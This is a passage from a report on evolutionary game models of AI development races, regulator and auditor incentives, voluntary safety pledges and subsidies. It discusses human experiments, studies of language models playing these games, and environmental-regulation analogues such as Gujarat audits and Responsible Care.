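Before collecting data, the researchers registered two hypotheses, that participants would act more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that their willingness to gamble in a separate lottery task would predict their unsafe choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. The table compares the results with the predictions of an evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han built for this game, at their reference setting of β = 2. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) reports these predictions from a reconstruction of the model. The observed figures exclude the first round.

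| Maximum risk | Average points if both are always safe | Average points if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices, predicted | Unsafe choices, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 1.9% | 56.4% |

The model predicts that unsafe play almost disappears between 60 and 90 percent. In the experiment, unsafe play didn't change, even though two players who were always unsafe at 90 percent could expect about an eighth of what two safe players would earn. Predicting 50 percent unsafe play in every treatment would have come much closer to the results than the reference model.

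Participants behaved somewhat less safely in the 10 percent treatment. But the researchers added this treatment after seeing that behaviour in the other two did not match their predictions, and it had a different mix of participants. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The differences between the 10 percent group and each of the others are statistically significant in simple comparisons, but not in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and risk preference and allow for the two players in a pair influencing each other.

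### Responding to rivals and falling behind

After the hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that participants responded to their rival's last move. Those who had just played safe had about 1.8 times the odds of playing unsafe next if their rival had just played unsafe rather than safe.

This result is weaker in the regression that the researchers planned in advance, which lets each pair have its own typical level of unsafe play. In that regression, the odds are only about 1.3 times as high, and the difference is not quite significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent reaction may therefore come from differences between pairs that lasted the whole race.

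The paper's title refers to a different finding, that falling behind makes people less safe. On average, participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. In the most detailed regression, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only when both players had just been safe. Among participants who had just made an unsafe choice, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to make another. In a regression that uses a single effect of position for all situations, being ahead is associated with slightly more unsafe play, but the estimate is not significant at the 5 percent level.

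The rules of the game could also explain some of the effect of falling behind. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone too far behind to catch up could play unsafe without that risk and collect more points per round. A real developer that trails its rivals can still have a disaster, so fear of falling behind may matter less in the AI industry than in this game, or may affect developers in other ways, such as through pressure from investors.

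### What weak selection does to the thresholds

The evolutionary model fitted the experiment best with a selection strength of β = 0.01 and a mutation rate of μ = 0.05, compared with β = 2 and μ = 0.02 in the reference version. At β = 2, a player is practically certain to copy someone who earned 50 points more, whereas at β = 0.01 the probability is 0.62.

The low β value looks less strange when converted to money. A β of 0.01 per point equals 0.5 per pound, not far from the 1.20 per euro that Traulsen and colleagues measured in students. The reference value equals 100 per pound, so the reference model assumed an implausibly strong response to small amounts of money.

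Frequent random switching between strategies removes the sharp upper threshold because it keeps the population mixed. Weak selection alone would not remove it. If the population contained only always-safe and always-unsafe players and mutations were very rare, β = 0.01 would still give more than 99 percent unsafe play at a maximum risk of 60 percent and almost none at 90 percent, because small advantages add up in a population of 100. In the early version of the race model, the share of unsafe developers also falls steeply at the same β, from 81 percent at a disaster risk of 0.75 to practically none at 0.9.

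The lower threshold still holds, because it only compares what developers earn when all are safe with what they earn when all are unsafe, and doesn't depend on how they learn. The upper threshold still marks the point where safety begins to have the advantage, but behaviour may differ little just below and just above it. A regulator that raised the risk to unsafe developers from just below 0.78 to just above it should not expect an industry to switch from unsafe to safe.

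The good fit is also weak evidence for the evolutionary model, because Fernández Domingos and Han calibrated it to the results of three treatments and did not validate it on other data.

### From online players to companies

The experiment tested the model under the conditions it assumes, with known payoffs, a visible rival, and no lobbying or hidden information. The model predicted 2 percent unsafe play, but the result was 56 percent, so its predictions for companies need further justification.

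But the experiment tested only part of the model. Evolutionary models predict what happens after players have copied one another's strategies many times, whereas each participant played a single race and never saw how other pairs did. People might have become much safer at 90 percent after losing their points a few times. A fairer test would have the same people play twenty races against changing rivals and see what others earned.

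Like the results of the Leipzig experiments and the studies of students, the 56 percent figure can't show how an AI company would decide. The participants were on average 28 years old, 44 percent came from South Africa, and they were playing for a bonus of a few pounds in a task that took about 20 minutes. A company might notice that mutual safety pays better and look for a way to agree on it, or it might face far stronger pressure to win. Fernández Domingos and Han add that the experiment involved only private risk, while many real safety failures harm other people.

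The tendency to respond to rivals is more likely to carry over to real developers than any percentage from the experiment, because it appears in many other experiments on repeated games and companies have obvious reasons to watch each other. If it does carry over, publishing each developer's safety practices could help by reassuring safe developers that their rivals are safe too, or hurt by revealing when a rival is cutting corners.

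### Language models as players

Since experiments with executives are expensive, researchers might want to use language models in place of human players. In August 2026, Pham and colleagues tested how well this works by having seven models play the same race. Each model played against copies of itself. The researchers then compared the 60 records of individual play from each model with 340 human records.

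The table shows how often each player was unsafe in the first five rounds. Statistical models predict a player's next move from five facts, such as the risk level and who is ahead. The last column gives the share of the prediction that depends on the rival's last move.

| Player | Unsafe choices | Weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
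| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| Humans | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano almost matches the human average but barely reacts to its rival. Claude Sonnet 5 gives the rival's last move about the same weight as people do, but is unsafe less than half as often. The figure for Claude Opus 5 is misleading because it was unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest, so its rival's last move mostly reflects the risk level. Its sharp response to risk is closer to that of the reference evolutionary model than to that of the human players.

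People also varied much more than GPT-5-nano. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play. All eleven occurred among humans, but three accounted for 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's records. The setup probably exaggerates the model's uniformity, because GPT-5-nano played against copies of itself while each human played against another person.

Telling a model that it represented a company with a high appetite for risk, instead of a low one, raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured risk preference had almost no correlation with unsafe play (−0.015). A researcher who gives models personalities to imitate different kinds of executives would therefore mostly measure the effect of the instructions.

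A model can also give sensible-looking answers without understanding the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model not among the seven compared, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent of the time. Its share of unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third depending on the story used to present the same game. The seven models did not take this test, and larger models might do much better. Understanding the game would not make a model behave like people, though, because the people in the study often chose options that lowered their expected earnings.

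Language models can't replace missing data on how developers behave. Changing only the language model moves the answer from 17 to 83 percent, and only a comparison with human players shows which answer is close. Even a model that matched the human results perfectly would only reproduce the behaviour of online participants in a short game, so we would learn no more about AI companies from it than from those participants.

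## What makes regulators and auditors do their job

In the race model, unsafe developers face a fixed chance of discovery, and the model leaves out whether anyone has an incentive to look for them. Real enforcement depends on people who bear its costs and may gain little from it. The model by Alalawi and colleagues treats regulators as players with their own interests and adds users, who decide whether to adopt AI.

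### A game with users, developers and regulators

Each round of the game brings together one user, one developer and one regulator, drawn at random from three populations. The user either trusts the AI system and adopts it, or doesn't adopt it. The developer either complies with the rules or violates them. The regulator either inspects, which always exposes any violation, or does nothing.

A safe system is worth U to a user and an unsafe one is worth ε·U. If ε is 0.2, an unsafe system is still useful, but only a fifth as useful as a safe one. If ε is negative, it harms the user. The developer earns revenue S from each adoption, and the regulator receives funding G, for example from a tax on AI sales. Punishing a violator costs the regulator a further amount, v. The other symbols have their usual meanings. These are the payoffs when the user adopts:

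| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Inspects | U | S − c | G − k |
| Complies | Does nothing | U | S − c | G |
| Violates | Inspects | ε·U | S − F | G − k − v |
| Violates | Does nothing | ε·U | S | G |

If the user stays away, there is no revenue or funding. A complying developer still pays c, an inspecting regulator still pays k, and everyone else gets zero.

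Let t be the share of users who trust. The average gain from each choice, compared with its alternative, is then:

Adopting: U·[x + ε(1−x)]

Complying: t·y·F − c

Inspecting: −k − t(1−x)·v

The last expression is negative whatever the three shares are. A regulator receives G whether or not it inspects, so inspecting only adds costs, and catching someone adds more. Regulators therefore stop inspecting, and developers then stop complying. The fine, F, does not appear in the expression, so no fine is large enough to prevent this. Users still adopt unsafe AI if it is useful to them, but the technology goes unused if it is harmful.

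This bleak result comes partly from the assumption that users respond to how safe AI is on average and can't identify safe developers. A developer that complies therefore sells no more than one that violates. If customers could tell which developers were safe, some developers might comply without any inspections.

### Rewarding regulators for catches

As a first remedy, Alalawi and colleagues consider having the government reward regulators for each violator they catch. The catch reward R in the basic model is this reward minus the cost of punishing, so a regulator gains t(1−x)·R − k from inspecting.

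If all users trust, t is 1 and the gains for developers and regulators are y·F − c and (1−x)·R − k respectively, the same as in the basic inspection game with perfect detection. Adding users as a third population therefore does not change compliance as long as they keep adopting.

Alalawi and colleagues simulate this version with c = 0.5, F = 1.5, k = 0.5 and R = 1.5. The equilibrium formulas give an inspection share of 0.5/1.5, or one third, and a compliance share of 1 − 0.5/1.5, or two thirds. As in the basic game, a higher fine would lower the inspection share but not change compliance.

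The population cycles around these values without settling at them. As in the basic game, each starting point produces its own closed loop, so the size of the swings depends on the starting shares that the modeller picked. With full trust, a population that starts with half of developers complying and half of regulators inspecting swings between 43 and 86 percent compliance, while one that starts with 20 percent of each swings between 18 and 97 percent. Compliance averages two thirds in both cases. Alalawi and colleagues describe what they see in two of their simulations as a "stable limit cycle", which these equations don't produce. A limit cycle is a single loop that nearby paths approach, so its size would be a prediction of the model.

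These loops can persist even when unsafe AI harms users. Trust grows over a full loop if users benefit on average from adopting AI. When two thirds of developers comply, users benefit on average unless an unsafe system does more than twice as much harm as a safe one does good (ε below −2). But the loops persist only in populations that start with enough trust. When unsafe AI is harmful, a population with no trust, no compliance and no inspection is also stable, and populations that start with too little trust end up there.

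Two statements in the 2024 preprint of this model need correcting. For harmful unsafe AI, there is an interior equilibrium at which all three populations are mixed:

t* = k(1−ε)/R

x* = −ε/(1−ε)

y* = c·R/(F·k·(1−ε))

The preprint omits k from the last formula and wrongly requires the reward for a catch to be smaller, rather than larger, than the cost of punishing. With ε = −0.1 and the simulation values, the correct inspection share is 91 percent, but the printed formula gives 45 percent. These errors have little effect on the conclusions because the population moves away from this point after any disturbance. A small rise in trust makes inspecting and complying more worthwhile, and more compliance raises trust further.

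The other error could mislead a policymaker. The preprint lists full trust and full compliance with no inspections as a stable outcome when unsafe AI is harmful and the fine exceeds the compliance cost. But without inspections, a developer that violates the rules saves the compliance cost and risks no fine, so the outcome can't last. Alalawi and colleagues' 2026 article presents the same two remedies as the preprint, and neither remedy depends on the two erroneous statements.

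### Users who check the regulator

The other remedy is to let users see each regulator's record and adopt AI only if the regulator does its job. A lax regulator then loses its funding, because nobody adopts the systems it oversees. A regulator's gain from inspecting becomes

t·G − k + t(1−x)·R

When all users trust conditionally and all developers comply, this equals G − k. In the basic game, full compliance was unstable because inspectors earned nothing when they found no violations. Here they still earn G, so full compliance can last if the funding exceeds the inspection cost and the fine exceeds the compliance cost.

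Conditional trust affects incentives only through the regulator's income. A developer under a lax regulator also loses its customers whether or not it complies, so only the fine gives it a reason to comply.

Alalawi and colleagues tested both remedies in finite populations with funding of 4, at inspection costs of 0.5 and 5. They varied the reward for a catch.

| How users decide | Unsafe AI is | Inspection cost of 0.5 | Inspection cost of 5 |
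|---|---|---|---|
| Without information about regulators | Still useful | Users adopt; enforcement and compliance come and go if the reward is large enough | Users adopt; developers are mostly unsafe |
| Without information about regulators | Harmful | No adoption | No adoption |
| Conditional trust | Still useful | Trust, enforcement and compliance last | Less adoption than without conditional trust; some enforcement and compliance if the reward is large enough |
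| Conditional trust | Harmful | Trust, enforcement and compliance last | Enforcement and compliance come and go if the reward is large enough |

When inspecting costs 0.5, a regulator facing conditional users and safe developers earns 3.5 by inspecting and nothing otherwise, so the populations spend more than 99 percent of their time with full trust, enforcement and compliance. When it costs 5, the same regulator would lose 1 by inspecting, so regulators stop. Developers then start violating the rules, and regulators resume inspecting only if the reward for catching a violation is above 1.5.

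When inspections are expensive and unsafe AI is still useful, users whose trust is conditional miss out on its benefits because they refuse to adopt it when regulators are lax. Alalawi and colleagues recommend that governments build their own capacity to assess large AI systems and subsidise organisations that make regulation more effective, partly to make inspections cheaper.

The conditional version has a weakness that its results don't show. Its users can only trust conditionally or stay away, while the other versions also let them adopt AI without checking the regulator. If we restore that option, users who don't check do as well as those who do, as long as every regulator inspects. If checking takes any time or money, they do better, so checking becomes rarer. With funding of 4 and an inspection cost of 0.5, regulators keep inspecting only while more than 12.5 percent of users check.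 Below that, regulators stop and developers begin to violate. Users then have a reason to start checking again if unsafe AI is harmful, but if it is still useful, those who don't check continue to do better and checking doesn't recover.

The remedy therefore needs only one careful user in eight, but it is fragile because nothing keeps that user careful. *Trust or Check?* (2026) includes a cost of monitoring in a repeated game between users and developers, where users can decide whether to adopt and monitor based on developers' past behavior. In that model, stronger punishment makes safe development more attractive, and weaker enforcement lets unsafe strategies persist or even dominate. But the model treats punishment as a fixed reduction in unsafe developers' payoffs, so it doesn't explain what would make a regulator impose it.

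It is also unclear how conditional trust would work with a single public regulator. Users who distrust it would have to avoid every AI system in the country, and its budget probably comes from general taxation rather than from adoption. Conditional trust fits competing private certifiers better, because customers can choose a product with a more reputable certificate. Alalawi and colleagues suggest creating a public register that links each AI system to its evaluations, and having evaluators publish their planned tests in advance.

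### Language models in the three roles

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had the language models GPT-4o and Mistral Large play this game. In each game, three copies of the same model played the user, the developer and the regulator without communicating. The games used the payoffs from Alalawi and colleagues, with ε set to 0.2 or −0.1, and lasted either one round or ten.

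In one-round games, conditional trust made GPT-4o more likely to trust as a user and to comply as a developer, but it had the opposite effect on Mistral Large. With conditional trust, Mistral Large's users mostly stayed away and its developers violated the rules, even at the low inspection cost, where the evolutionary model predicts lasting trust and compliance. Without conditional trust and at the high inspection cost, Mistral Large mostly chose trust, compliance and inspection, which the evolutionary model rules out.

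Ten-round games gave mixed results. When GPT-4o played the roles, developers and regulators started out cooperative but became less so, and users showed little trust throughout. When Mistral Large played them, cooperation fell at first but recovered after a few rounds. In a further test with conditional trust, Buscemi and colleagues gave one player at a time a personality, such as a risk-averse user or a strict regulator. In most of these games, users chose not to use the AI, developers broke the rules and regulators did nothing.

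Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that GPT-4o's reluctance to trust may reflect public opinion in its training data, but they did not test this. As with language models playing the race game, the models' answers depend too much on the choice of model to serve as evidence about people. They may be useful as a warning to any agency that plans to use a language model to help draft or enforce rules, since switching models could reverse the advice it receives.

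### Supervising the regulator from above

Environmental researchers have mostly approached the problem by including a higher level of government in their models. In China, the central government sets pollution policy and local governments enforce it. *Implementation of a multi-agent environmental regulation strategy under Chinese fiscal decentralization* (Jiang, You and colleagues, 2019) models central planners, local regulators and polluting firms as three groups that adjust to one another. The central government judges local officials mainly on economic growth, so they have a reason to tolerate pollution and collude with the firms that cause it. Local officials also control much of the information that reaches the central government.

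A small extension of the earlier worked example shows what supervision can achieve. Complying costs a firm 2, the fine is 8, and an inspection costs the local regulator 1. Suppose local regulators gain nothing from catching violators, but a regulator that fails to inspect loses 5 if the central government finds out. The central government pays 1 to check on a local regulator and gains 4 if it finds that the regulator failed to inspect.

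Local regulators are indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the central government checks 20 percent of them, because the expected penalty of 1 then equals the cost of an inspection. The central government is indifferent between checking and not checking when 25 percent of local regulators don't inspect. So 75 percent of them inspect on average, a violating firm expects to lose 6, and every firm complies. In the original example, rewarding regulators for catches produced only 75 percent compliance. Supervision does better because a local regulator has to inspect even when there are no violations to find.

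However, the penalty paradox now applies to the central government and local regulators. If the penalty for lax regulators doubles to 10, the central government checks only 10 percent of them, and a quarter remain lax. Reducing the cost of a central check from 1 to 0.5 works better, raising the share of local regulators who inspect to 87.5 percent. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that lower regulatory costs at the central level help the whole system converge on enforcement and reduced pollution.

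Collusion makes supervision much harder. A firm that avoids an inspection can save 2 by violating the rules, and it could offer all of that to the regulator as a bribe. The regulator then gains 3 by not inspecting, 2 from the bribe and 1 from the saved inspection cost. With a penalty of 5, the central government must check 60 percent of local regulators to deter this, compared with 20 percent without collusion. If the penalty is below 3, even checking all of them is not enough.

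Jiang and colleagues also conclude that local governments cannot keep up a "race to the bottom" indefinitely, even if the central government does not regulate at all. In the extended example, however, no local regulator inspects when there are no central checks, and the baseline of Alalawi and colleagues gives the same result. Local governments could correct themselves only if they gained something from enforcement besides central approval, such as cleaner air for their residents. Whether they do is an empirical question, and Jiang and colleagues note that stricter regulation had not noticeably halted environmental decline in China. In 2013, smog covered 25 provinces and more than 100 cities.

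Both levels of this arrangement depend on someone at the top wanting to find lax regulators. The central government in the example values each discovery at 4. If that value fell below 1, it would stop supervising, and the rest of the arrangement would fail. A model with another level of supervisors would have the same problem at that level.

### Paying private auditors

A government could instead hand the technical work to private auditors and use money to keep them honest. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extends the race model to this arrangement. The journal version (Bova, 2024) adds several checks on the results.

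Each auditor chooses whether to invest in good tools and staff. A good auditor detects unsafe development 60 percent of the time but loses 1 per company, because its costs exceed its fees. A weak auditor detects nothing and breaks even. A company caught developing unsafely must slow to half the speed of a safe one. The government wants good auditors but can't tell in advance which ones are good, and a flat subsidy wouldn't help, because weak auditors would collect it too.

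Companies, by contrast, learn how good their auditor is before they choose how safe to be. They can be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only under a good auditor.

Bova and colleagues compare two ways for a government to pay auditors. Under a bounty, the government pays an auditor only for catching unsafe companies. Under what they call a vigilant incentive, the government always pays the auditor but takes the money back if the auditor missed a violation. The table shows an auditor's average payoff for a payment of 1.2, the amount they use in most of their simulations.

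| Companies are | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, weak auditor | Vigilant, good auditor | Vigilant, weak auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a weak auditor does better in every row. A payment of 1.2 is too small, because a 60 percent chance of earning it is worth 0.72 and good auditing costs 1. A larger bounty would make good auditing profitable while companies were unsafe, but they would respond by behaving safely whenever they saw a good auditor. That auditor would then lose money, because it would have nobody to catch and would still have to cover the cost of good auditing.

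This result differs from the inspection game, where a larger catch reward increases compliance, because companies here know how good their auditor is. If they couldn't tell good auditors from weak ones, some would violate under a good auditor by mistake, and the bounties for catching them would pay for the auditing. With a bounty of 5, the inspection formula would then give 1 − 1/(0.6 × 5), or 67 percent compliance, provided the penalty for getting caught was large enough. The same bounty can't sustain good auditing when companies know their auditor's quality. AI probably falls between these two cases, since a developer that works with an evaluator for weeks will learn a lot about its methods.

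Vigilant incentives work in the row where companies respond to the auditor. A good auditor keeps its payment because its clients are safe, while a weak one loses it because its clients are unsafe. The payment must exceed the extra cost of good auditing, which is 1 here. If weak auditors sometimes catch a violation, the payment must be somewhat larger, because they then sometimes keep it.

Some auditors still do poor work under the scheme. When companies are always safe, a weak auditor earns more than a good one, so auditors can become complacent until unsafe development returns. When companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does, good auditing also loses money. Bova and colleagues see an advantage in this second case, because auditors give up where auditing has no effect, which limits what is called over-regulation in these models. They find that a government regulator with the same detection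 rate reduces risk more but also over-regulates more. That comparison assumes the government regulator always does high-quality work, but Alalawi and colleagues find that regulators have no reason to.

In the journal version's checks, the scheme becomes less effective when the number of AI companies is cut from 50 to 10, but cutting the number of auditors to 10 makes no difference. Paying a tenth of the money as bounties does little damage, but paying a fifth destabilises the whole system. A separate penalty for auditors who negligently allow a disaster can almost eliminate weak auditing, but good auditors may leave the market if they also risk the penalty.

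### What the government has to see

The government can take back a payment only if it learns that the auditor missed a violation. The model assumes that it always does. If it discovered only some missed violations, a weak auditor with unsafe clients would keep its payment the rest of the time, so the payment multiplied by the chance of discovery would have to exceed 1. The government would have to pay more than 2 per company if it discovered half of the missed violations, and more than 10 if it discovered a tenth.

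Bova proposes that governments monitor AI incidents to detect bad audits. But because disasters are rare, a company could skip its tests for years without an accident, and its auditor would be paid for every audit. If an accident does happen, the government learns about the bad audit only after the harm it should have prevented. The government also has to show that a competent auditor would have found the problem, which is difficult when nobody yet knows how to test for a new ability.

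Bova and colleagues recognise that governments would need to monitor AI companies independently, and say that private auditing would complement public regulation, not replace it, which limits the savings from private auditing. A government that can't afford to evaluate every system might still be able to re-evaluate a random sample and compare its results with the auditors' reports. This can expose a careless audit without an accident having to happen first, even if the company turns out to be safe.

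### Changing how auditors worked in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested something close to this with real auditors. Factories had to commission yearly pollution audits, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. An auditor that reported high emissions risked losing a client. Bova and colleagues expect the same pressure in AI, where companies may pay more to auditors they believe will judge them favourably.

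For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years. They changed several things at once for a randomly chosen group of factories: they assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technical staff repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

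Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

The experiment supports the most important link in the auditing model, that companies behave better when they face better auditors. It also supports paying auditors whether or not they find violations. Auditors in Gujarat earned the accuracy bonus for a correct reading above or below the limit, so they could still earn it if every factory complied. A bounty for finding violations would pay nothing in that case, and it would also tempt auditors to exaggerate.

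But the experiment did not compare a bounty with a vigilant incentive, and it made its changes all at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have been enough to remove the fear of losing a client, or the repeated measurements might have produced most of the effect. The auditors in Gujarat also failed in a different way from those in the model. They had the instruments but reported false numbers, whereas Bova and colleagues assume that weak auditors lack the tools to find violations and that all auditors report what they find.

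The reform would be harder to copy for AI. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and compare the result with a legal limit. Repeating an AI evaluation requires access to the same version of the system, which the developer might change in the meantime, and agreement on what counts as a dangerous result. Random assignment also requires a pool of qualified auditors with no ties to the companies, which is easier to find for factory emissions than for the most advanced AI systems.

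## Voluntary pledges and rewards

In the models discussed so far, regulators and auditors check all developers, including those that never agreed to the rules. A voluntary system lets each developer choose whether to promise safe conduct and punishes only those that break that promise. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) add such a pledge to the race model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They argue that it reduces unsafe development where developers want safety but can't achieve it alone, without stopping them from taking risks where doing so is beneficial.

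### How the pledge works

Two developers meet before a short race, and each decides whether it is willing to pledge. The pledge takes effect only if both are willing. Each developer follows one of these strategies:

- pledge, be safe if the rival also pledges, and be unsafe if it refuses
- do the same, and also punish a rival that breaks its pledge
- pledge, then be unsafe anyway
- refuse to pledge and be unsafe
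- refuse to pledge and be safe

A developer that refuses to pledge can be unsafe without penalty. If a developer breaks a pledge, its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. In the main simulations, punishment cuts the pledge-breaker's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, so it loses the race to a safe developer, which moves at a speed of 1.

The table shows what a developer earns per round, counting only the prize, with the same numbers as in the original race.

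| What happens | Disaster risk of 0.2 | Disaster risk of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pledge and keep the pledge | 50 | 50 |
| At least one refuses, and both are unsafe | 60 | 30 |
| The developer breaks the pledge, its rival keeps it, and nobody punishes | 120 | 60 |
| The developer breaks the pledge, its rival keeps it, and punishment follows | 0 | 0 |

Pledging is attractive because it is conditional. In the original race, a safe developer that meets an unsafe one earns nothing. A willing pledger that meets a refuser is unsafe too, so its willingness costs it nothing. If punishment deters cheating, the choice is therefore between 50, when both keep a pledge, and what two unsafe developers earn. Pledging wins when

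p_r > 1 − 1/s

With s = 1.5 and effective punishment, pledges lower the risk above which learning favours safety from 0.78 to 0.33, the lower edge of the dilemma zone. They therefore remove the dilemma zone.

### When it beats punishing everyone

At a risk of 0.2, slowing every unsafe developer to a speed of 0.5 counts as over-regulation in the model. Under the pledge system, developers refuse to pledge and earn 60 instead of 50. At a risk of 0.6, the same punishment works equally well with or without pledges.

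Pledges can help a little in the dilemma zone if punishment is weak. Suppose unsafe developers move at a speed of 2, punishment cuts this only to 1.5, and the risk is again 0.6. Punishing everyone then never makes the industry safe, because an unsafe developer still beats a safe one. With pledges, the industry cycles. Sincere pledgers displace refusers, cheats displace sincere pledgers, and refusers displace cheats because cheats slow each other down. In a population of 100 with β = 1 and free pledges, the industry is safe about 14 percent of the time.

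Han and colleagues stress that a regulator rarely knows the disaster risk early enough to punish only where punishment helps. *Voluntary safety pledges overcome over-regulation dilemma in AI development*, a short summary of the same work by Han, Santos and colleagues, adds that simple rewards for safety do not fully solve this problem either.

But a fine of the right size can also separate low-risk races from high-risk ones without anyone knowing the risk. Suppose every unsafe developer pays 50 per round, half the value of the prize. At a risk of 0.2, an unsafe developer still does better than a safe one, earning 70 rather than 50 if its rival is safe and 10 rather than nothing if its rival is unsafe. At a risk of 0.6, a safe developer does better whatever its rival does. The better choice switches from unsafe to safe at a risk of 0.33, the same threshold as with pledges. The regulator has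 to know the size of the prize instead of the risk, and developers in low-risk races earn only 10 each unless the regulator returns the fines. The comparison that favours pledges is with a punishment so severe that no developer would choose to bear it.

Pledges also serve the developers' joint interest, which may differ from the public's. If outsiders lose as much in a disaster as the developer does, the lower threshold falls to 0.17. Developers would still refuse to pledge at any risk below 0.33, and nobody could punish them for refusing.

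### Seeing a breach, punishing it and leaving the pledge

At a risk of 0.6 and without punishment, a developer that pledges falsely earns 60 against a sincere one, which earns nothing, as in the original race. If making or breaking a pledge does not reduce a developer's payoff, and nobody can identify false pledgers in advance, the pledge has no effect between two developers that have made it. Learning then favours safety only when the risk is above 0.78, as before.

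Someone therefore has to notice breaches, although not all of them. Suppose everyone else keeps the pledge and each breach leads to a lost race with probability q. Cheating then pays less than keeping the pledge if

q > 1 − 1/(2s(1 − p_r))

At a risk of 0.6, q has to exceed one in six, and a q of one in two is enough anywhere inside the dilemma zone. These requirements are modest, but the punishment has to arrive while the race is still on, so a report two years after a product launch would not slow anyone down.

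The rival or the institution must also be willing to punish. Han and colleagues assume that a punishing rival also slows itself down. If its speed falls from 1 to 0.7, it still overtakes a cheat moving at 0.5 and wins 70 per round, whereas it would have won nothing without punishing. If its speed falls to zero, it wins nothing either way. Pledgers who leave the punishing to others then do equally well, and cheats survive in the simulations.

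It is hard to see how one AI company could slow another by two thirds. It might publish evidence of the breach or sue over a contract, but competition law often restricts what companies can do together to penalise each other. Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could enforce safety agreements, and that an international institution would probably have to back them because the race is global.

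Finally, a developer must not be able to leave the pledge when keeping it becomes a burden. The model fixes each developer's strategy for the whole race. If a developer could withdraw halfway and escape punishment, it would gain as much as from an unpunished breach. A public withdrawal is less harmful than a secret one because the rival can respond, but a rival that has already spent months on safety tests may be too far behind for a response to help.

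The number of developers also matters, but each agreement in the model involves only two companies. An agreement among five that requires all of them to join fails if one refuses. If it takes effect without the fifth, the other four are again developing safely while competing with an unsafe rival.

### Paying firms to comply

Governments can also encourage safety by paying for it. Environmental models often include subsidies for firms that comply. These subsidies can typically raise compliance, but they cost the regulator money and can weaken its motive to enforce. In the inspection game, the outcome depends on how the regulator pays.

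In the earlier worked example, complying costs 2, the fine is 8, an inspection costs 1 and catching a violation is worth 4. The table adds a subsidy of 1, which the regulator pays from its own budget.

| Who receives the subsidy | Inspection share | Compliance share | Subsidy cost per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25% | 75% | 0 |
| Every developer that complies | 12.5% | 75% | 0.75 |
| Only developers that an inspection finds complying | 22% | 60% | 0.13 |
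| Every developer in advance, but violators who are caught repay it | 22% | 80% | 0.96 |

Paying every complier has the same effect as halving the compliance cost, so in equilibrium it reduces only inspections. The regulator spends 0.75 per developer and saves 0.125 on inspections. It also needs a way to recognise compliers without inspecting them, which would make the inspections largely unnecessary.

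Paying developers only after they pass an inspection lowers compliance, as the bonuses did in the earlier laboratory example, because it makes inspecting safe developers more expensive. Paying in advance raises compliance, because the regulator recovers the subsidy when it catches a violator, which makes the catch worth 5. This second scheme, a pledge with money attached, produces the highest compliance in the table, but the regulator pays almost the full subsidy to every developer.

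A subsidy slightly above 2 would make every developer comply without the threat of a fine, again assuming the regulator can recognise compliance. Announcing a 26 percent inspection rate and keeping to it would also produce full compliance, at about an eighth of the cost.

Rewards are even more expensive in the race. Paying safe developers 50 per round has the same effect on their choices as fining unsafe ones 50, so it also makes developers safe only when the risk is above 0.33. But two safe developers would then receive 100 per round between them, as much as the prize. A government might accept that for a cheap safety measure with a small prize at stake. It is much less likely to do so for a race to dominate an AI market, unless the reward costs it little, such as a faster review.

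### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studies Responsible Care, a pledge with almost no punishment behind it that the main US chemical trade association launched in 1989. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so each company had a stake in how the others behaved.

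The association required its roughly 180 members to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain procedures but did not specify how much pollution to cut. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association, and no outsider had to check it. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

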